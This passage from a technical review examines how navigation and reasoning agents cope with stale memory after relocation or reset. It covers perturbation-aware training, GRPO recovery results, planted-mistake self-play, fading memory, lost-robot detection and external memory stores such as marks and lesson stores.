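A random start and a memory reset leave the robot in the same state, so random starts are useful practice for memory loss. They are less useful where the agent changes the world as it works, because a new episode contains no half-finished work. The robot is at cell 2 with a count of two only if it has been relocated with its memory intact. If training never includes this kind of relocation, the robot's reward never depends on what it does in that state.

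With practice at being moved, the robot could learto notice when it happens. The doors are at cells 4, 9 and 17, so the second and third are eight steps apart. A robot moved from cell 12 to cell 2 reaches a door only five steps after the last one. If it also remembered the number of steps since the last door, it could tell that something was wrong, drive on, and work out its position from the distance to the next door. A robot that is never moved would gain little from remembering the steps, because the door count alone is enough.

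A small programming error can make this kind of training ineffective. Many training programs clear a recurrent network's hidden state whenever the environment reports the end of an episode, so a programmer who moves the agent by restarting the environment may erase the stale memory that the agent was supposed to practise with. The relocation has to happen within the episode, and later rewards still have to count towards earlier actions.

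The rate of disturbance matters too. Suppose the robot keeps a belief about its position, expects a wall, and gets the reading "door". Its sensor mistakes a wall for a door 1% of the time, and a relocation puts it in a random cell, which has a door in 3 cases out of 20. If training moves the robot at one step in ten, the chance that it has just been moved is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.15}{0.1 \times 0.15 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = 62.5\%.$$

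If people actually move the robot at one step in 10,000, the chance that it has been moved, given such a reading, is only 0.15%. A robot that learned to discard its memory after one such reading would nearly always discard a correct memory.

### How much practice has helped

Lin, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Deviation-Robust Agent Navigation via Perturbation-Aware Contrastive Learning*, tested a mild form of this training on agents that follow written directions through a building. As in the *StratXplore* experiments, the agent moves between neighbouring viewpoints. Their method, PROPER, blocks the connection the agent is about to use, so the agent has to go to another viewpoint nearby. The new correct route makes a short detour and then rejoins the old one.

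PROPER first trains the agent without these blockages and disturbs a route only after the agent has begun to follow it correctly. An additional training objective makes the network's final hidden state resemble the one produced by the correct route for that situation and differ from those produced by other routes. This is meant to help the network distinguish disturbed runs from undisturbed ones.

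The table gives success rates in buildings that the agents had not seen in training.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed, ordinary training | Disturbed, PROPER training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDropout (recurrent) | 45.9% | 23.9% | 30.3% |
| RelGraph (graph-based) | 52.5% | 27.5% | 31.7% |
| VLN-BERT (transformer) | 61.5% | 38.8% | 42.9% |

The blockages lowered each agent's score by more than 20 points, and PROPER recovered between 17% and 29% of the loss. The real gain may be smaller, because agents trained only on undisturbed routes scored 1 to 2 points higher in a separate comparison of training methods than in the table. This reduces PROPER's advantage to between 2.2 and 4.4 points. Mixing disturbed routes into training without the extra objective raised scores by between 0.8 and 2.8 points.

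After longer training, PROPER raised the agents' success on undisturbed routes in unseen buildings by 1 to 3 points. But it made EnvDropout's routes less direct, increasing their average length from 10.7 to 14.7 metres.

The agent chose each detour itself and observed where it went, so its record of its own movements stayed correct. PROPER therefore trained it to rejoin a route, which is only part of what a relocated agent has to do. Conrad and colleagues' drone had practice closer to a relocation, but its altered memory still caused extra collisions.

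An agent can also get useful practice from its own mistakes. Li, Wan and colleagues, in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), started from ScaleVLN, an agent that had learned to follow directions by imitating expert routes, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. They called the result NavGRPO, after the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each set of directions, the agent makes eight attempts, choosing its actions partly at random. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward $r_k$ with the average for the group:

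$$\hat{A}_k = r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)$$

Training makes actions from attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_k$ more likely and actions from attempts with a negative $\hat{A}_k$ less likely. The reward is higher the closer the agent stops to the goal, and it falls by a quarter of a point if the path is twice as long as necessary. The random choices lead the agent off the expert's route often enough for it to learn what to do there, without any injected disturbance.

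The recovery test forced each agent to begin with the three actions it rated least likely, in a benchmark where routes average only about six moves.

| Agent | Success, undisturbed | Success, three forced actions | SPL, undisturbed | SPL, three forced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleVLN | 79.4% | 74.2% | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| NavGRPO | 81.9% | 75.4% | 72.7% | 62.7% |

The researchers emphasise that NavGRPO's SPL after the disturbance was 14.89 points higher than ScaleVLN's. Nearly all of that difference comes from shorter paths. NavGRPO reached the goal only 1.2 points more often, and its success rate fell slightly more than ScaleVLN's, by 6.5 points against 5.2. Both agents usually recovered from the bad start, but ScaleVLN took a much longer route. A reward that penalises long paths would be expected to reduce such detours.

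The comparison is also flawed because each agent was forced to take its own least likely actions, so the two may have ended up in different places, some harder to return from than others. Fresh starts from those places would have shown how much the location itself mattered. As with PROPER, the agent's map recorded the forced moves, so its memory was still correct.

This kind of training takes a lot of time and computer memory. Doubling the attempts per instruction from 8 to 16 doubled both, but raised success on undisturbed runs by less than a tenth of a point.

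### When the agent almost never recovers

If the only reward is for reaching the goal, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because every reward is then zero and equals the average. This is a serious problem for an agent that has just started learning to recover. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability

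$$1 - (1-p)^G.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $G = 8$, that is 7.7%, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted.

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) showed the effect in a small maze. They first trained an agent to go from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, rewarding it only for arriving in time. They then continued training it from a side corridor, where it had to backtrack through a narrow junction to rejoin the route it knew.

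With the reward alone, the agent wandered around the side corridor for a long time before its success rate began to rise. Training was overwriting the old skill while the agent looked for a new one, so even after it found the junction, it often failed to follow the route it had learned. It also became less reliable when it started from the original corner.

To remedy this, the researchers stored the part of each attempt that led back to the known route, even if the attempt never reached the goal, and trained the agent to imitate those parts. The agent learned to recover much sooner and still succeeded as often as before when starting from the original corner. Lan and colleagues' self-trajectory augmentation also starts from what the agent could once do, but it stores starting states instead of movements to copy.

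The maze was a simplified version of the team's main experiment, in which the wrong information was text. A language model solves a mathematics problem step by step, and each step it writes serves as its memory for the next. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues cut off a correct solution partway, added a short continuation containing a mistake, and let the model carry on. During training, the same model also acted as a "polluter", rewarded whenever its mistake led to a wrong answer. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, on problems it reliably solved without interference.

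| Training | Correct answers after a planted mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 14.7% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 44.4% |
| Reward, plus imitation of repairs written by GPT-5 | 66.9% |
| Reward, plus imitation of the model's own repairs | 98.7% |

The researchers showed the model both the correct and the corrupted passage and asked it to fix the mistake. They then trained it to write that repair when it saw only the corrupted passage. The model's own repairs worked better than GPT-5's, probably because they were closer to what it might have written. GPT-5 wrote the mistakes used in the test, so the trained model had not simply learned to spot its own style of error.

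This is the largest improvement that any of these studies found, but the task makes recovery easier because the model can still see the question and can always work out the answer again. Such practice could not help the robot that had to return a block to its original tray, once both trays were empty and its memory recorded the wrong one.

### Keeping less in memory

A designer can also limit how much old information the agent carries. If somebody moves the agent with a small probability $\rho$ at each step, the chance that a window of its last $L$ steps includes a move is $1 - (1-\rho)^L$. With one move per thousand steps on average, that is 0.4% for a window of four steps, 9.5% for a hundred, and 63% for a thousand. A short window therefore almost never contains stale information.

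How much a short memory window hurts performance depends on how far back the useful information lies. A four-step window would protect Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents from stale memory, but it would leave them hardly able to do the task, because they used about 1,000 steps of history.

Letting memories fade is less abrupt than limiting them to a window. *Fast and Forgetful Memory*, a 2023 design, builds this fading into the network. In 2026 corridor tests by Shchendrigin and colleagues, the design worked when information went out of date at regular intervals but not when the intervals varied, as they would with relocations.

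A designer can add fading after training. An agent that retrieves stored observations could multiply each observation's weight by $1-\rho$ for every step since it was stored. The combined factor is the probability that nobody has moved the agent since then. With one move per thousand steps, a record of the agent's position would lose half its weight after 693 steps. This requires no retraining, but it may cause new errors because the policy trained with a memory that didn't fade this way.

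The same discount would be wrong for many other facts. In the water maze, the hidden platform stayed in place whenever the agent moved, so discounting its stored location would only have lost accurate information. Relocation makes an agent's stored position and progress unreliable, but not its knowledge of the building. A system that stores its map separately from its position estimate can discount the estimate and keep the map, but a recurrent network's hidden state may mix the two.

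### Detecting the failure

An agent that notices the failure can keep a long memory and discard it only when necessary. Robots that track their position do something similar when they add random particles, or guesses about where they are, after a run of surprising sensor readings. But a robot may also have to move somewhere else before it can work out its position from those readings.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that used a learned network to help choose where the robot should go. The robot estimated its position from its wheel sensors and, separately, by matching laser readings to a map. The wheel-sensor estimate drifts slowly but never jumps, while map matching is usually accurate but can suddenly go wrong when people block the view. The system treated the robot as lost if the two estimates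 differed too much or the map matching became too uncertain.

It then headed for a "recovery point", a place on the map with many sharp corners that the laser could recognise. It scored each point on three things:

- the number of corners nearby;
- the distance from there to the final goal;
- how easy the point would be to reach through the crowd.

The third score came from a network the robot already had from learning to avoid people. This network estimated the robot's future reward from its laser readings, speed and goal location. Fan and colleagues gave the network each recovery point in place of the goal, so a high estimate meant the path was probably clear. The robot kept recalculating the scores as people moved, and sometimes changed its destination on the way.

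The table compares the robot with and without this recovery system in three simulated crowds. Each cell gives the rate without it, then with it.

| Scene | Got lost | Got stuck | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 63%, 36% | 17%, 3% | 20%, 61% |
| Supermarket | 86%, 20% | 10%, 12% | 4%, 68% |
| Airport | 71%, 10% | 5%, 28% | 24%, 62% |

The robot succeeded much more often, but in the airport it also got stuck more than five times as often, partly because the aisles were narrow. On the runs it completed, it was slightly slower in all three scenes.

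These robots got lost because people blocked their view, and the design suits that cause better than a relocation. If somebody carried the robot to another room, its wheels would not turn, so a correct match to the map would disagree with the wheel sensors and rightly set off the alarm. But the system would then plan its route to the recovery point from the last position given by the wheel sensors, which would be in the old room. Newer position trackers, such as the 2025 single-scan method described earlier, avoid this by searching the whole map.

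An agent with a learned policy but no map needs another way to detect relocation. One possible sign is a drop in its own estimate of future reward. Lan and colleagues found that this estimate was much lower in the unfamiliar states where their agents fell over. Another possible sign is the error in a prediction of the next observation. Both signs also respond to things unrelated to relocation, such as an unusual room or a person walking past.

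False alarms can easily outweigh the benefit. Let $r$ be the share of episodes in which somebody moves the agent, $h$ the chance that the detector notices, and $b$ the success that clearing the memory then wins back. Let $F$ be the chance of a false alarm in an undisturbed episode and $c$ the success that clearing a correct memory costs. The detector helps on average only if

$$r\,h\,b > (1-r)\,F\,c.$$

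In the earlier invented example, stale memory lowered success by 25 points. Suppose that losing a correct memory lowers it by 30, that someone moves the agent in 2% of episodes, and that the detector catches 80% of the moves. If it also raises a false alarm at one step in a thousand and episodes last 500 steps, 39% of undisturbed episodes contain at least one false alarm. Correct detections then raise average success by 0.4 points, while false alarms lower it by 11.6. To break even, the detector could raise a false alarm at no more than about one step in 36,500.

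By the same numbers, clearing the memory after a single alarm is worthwhile only if the probability that the agent has really been moved exceeds $c/(b+c)$, which is 55% here. With this detector, a move would have set off the alarm in only about 4% of the episodes with an alarm.

For the drone of Conrad and colleagues, $b$ was negative, because the altered memory was still better than none.

The agent could respond less drastically to an alarm by setting its old memory aside, looking around, and restoring the memory if the next few observations fit it. The M3P planner does something similar when it tracks several possible positions and moves to rule some of them out. Every alarm would still take the agent some time, but a false one would no longer destroy its memory.

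### Keeping information outside the policy

An agent that leaves marks in its surroundings can look at them again after losing its memory. If the robot put a sticker on the tray it took the block from, it could identify the right tray even with an empty memory. As long as the sticker stayed visible, the best possible success rate after a reset would rise from the earlier limit of one in four to 100%.

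Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made another specific observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page before closing a book. Seeing the folded corner later proves that the reader once saw that page unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from the history without making the next observation harder to predict.

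The experiments used reactive agents in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. The agent had to find a goal but saw only the cells around it, each with a faint pattern of dots. In some runs, the shortest path to the goal was visible on the floor. A simple agent with 16 weights (adjustable numbers) for each action earned more reward with the path than one with 64 weights earned without it. Without the path, agents of this type needed at least 256 weights for each action to reach the goal.

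This experiment measured memory in the agent's weights, which hold what it has learned over all its training. A reset instead erases the hidden state, which holds what has happened in the current episode. The result shows that a mark can replace something the agent would otherwise have to store, but Martin and colleagues did not move their agents or erase anything during an episode.

In the version closest to breadcrumbs, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. The trail seemed to increase the total reward for agents of nearly every size, though it clearly made up for having a smaller network at only one size. A neural network that learned from stored experience could not learn a good policy in this setting, presumably because that experience contained trails that no longer existed.

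A trail is of limited help to a relocated agent. An agent put down away from the trail sees nothing useful, and one put down on it can't tell which way to go, because these trails had no direction. A trail can also mislead an agent, as when one of the fixed paths led towards the goal and then turned away. The simple agents still did better with that path than without it in some comparisons, but the neural networks showed no such benefit. Arrows would show an agent which way to follow a trail, as long as they still pointed the right way.

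An agent can also keep information in a store that it searches. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) tested this with a vision-language model that has to bring a simulated robot arm within five centimetres of a cube. The store holds short lessons that the model wrote after earlier attempts, each saved with the first camera image from its attempt. At the start of a new attempt, software finds the lessons whose images and arm positions best match the current ones and adds them to the model's instructions.

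A fixed version of the model succeeded in 49 of 100 attempts with the store attached and 15 without it. Tu had registered most of the hypotheses and tests before training, but not this comparison. The registered comparison used two different versions of the model, which scored 49 and 26. The original model, with no extra training, scored 48 with the store.

Tu also tried to train the lessons into the model's weights. That version succeeded 26 times and a version that learned only the actions succeeded 25 times, but the test was too small to rule out a gain of 10 points. The trained versions all shifted their first movement by roughly the same amount in every attempt, whereas the model with the store adjusted its movement to where the cube was.

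The advantage was smaller on a harder task, at 6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 16.4. In the 29 attempts that succeeded only with the store, the arm usually moved steadily towards the cube from the start. It went off course and came back in only 10% of them, so the store rarely helped by rescuing an attempt that had gone wrong.

Neither Martin and colleagues nor Tu tested relocation or a memory reset, so most of the next table is inferred from how the methods work. The last row describes a store like the one Saha gave a coding agent.

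| Where the information is | After a memory reset | After a relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the surroundings | Available if the agent can see them | Still correct, but perhaps out of sight |
| Lessons from earlier tasks | Available | General advice still holds, but the agent may need different lessons |
| A store of facts about the current task | Available if something returns them to the agent | Facts about the goal still hold, but the recorded position is wrong |

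None of these works after every change to the world. If somebody swaps the trays' contents or moves the sticker, the mark becomes outdated, just as a hidden state would, and clearing the agent's memory no longer removes the error.

Lessons retrieved from a searchable store can also go out of date if the scene changes after the search. Tu's simulator automatically reset after 24 seconds, putting the arm and the cube in a new arrangement, and the software controlling the agent did not detect the change. Long attempts therefore included an accidental disturbance much like a relocation, and lessons chosen for the first arrangement might not have fitted the second. Tu also reported the results excluding successes after the reset, which left 48 with the store and 12 without it. We can't tell from these counts which version handled the change better, because nearly half the attempts with the store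 had already succeeded before it happened. An agent that searched its store again whenever the scene changed could at least replace the lessons that no longer applied.
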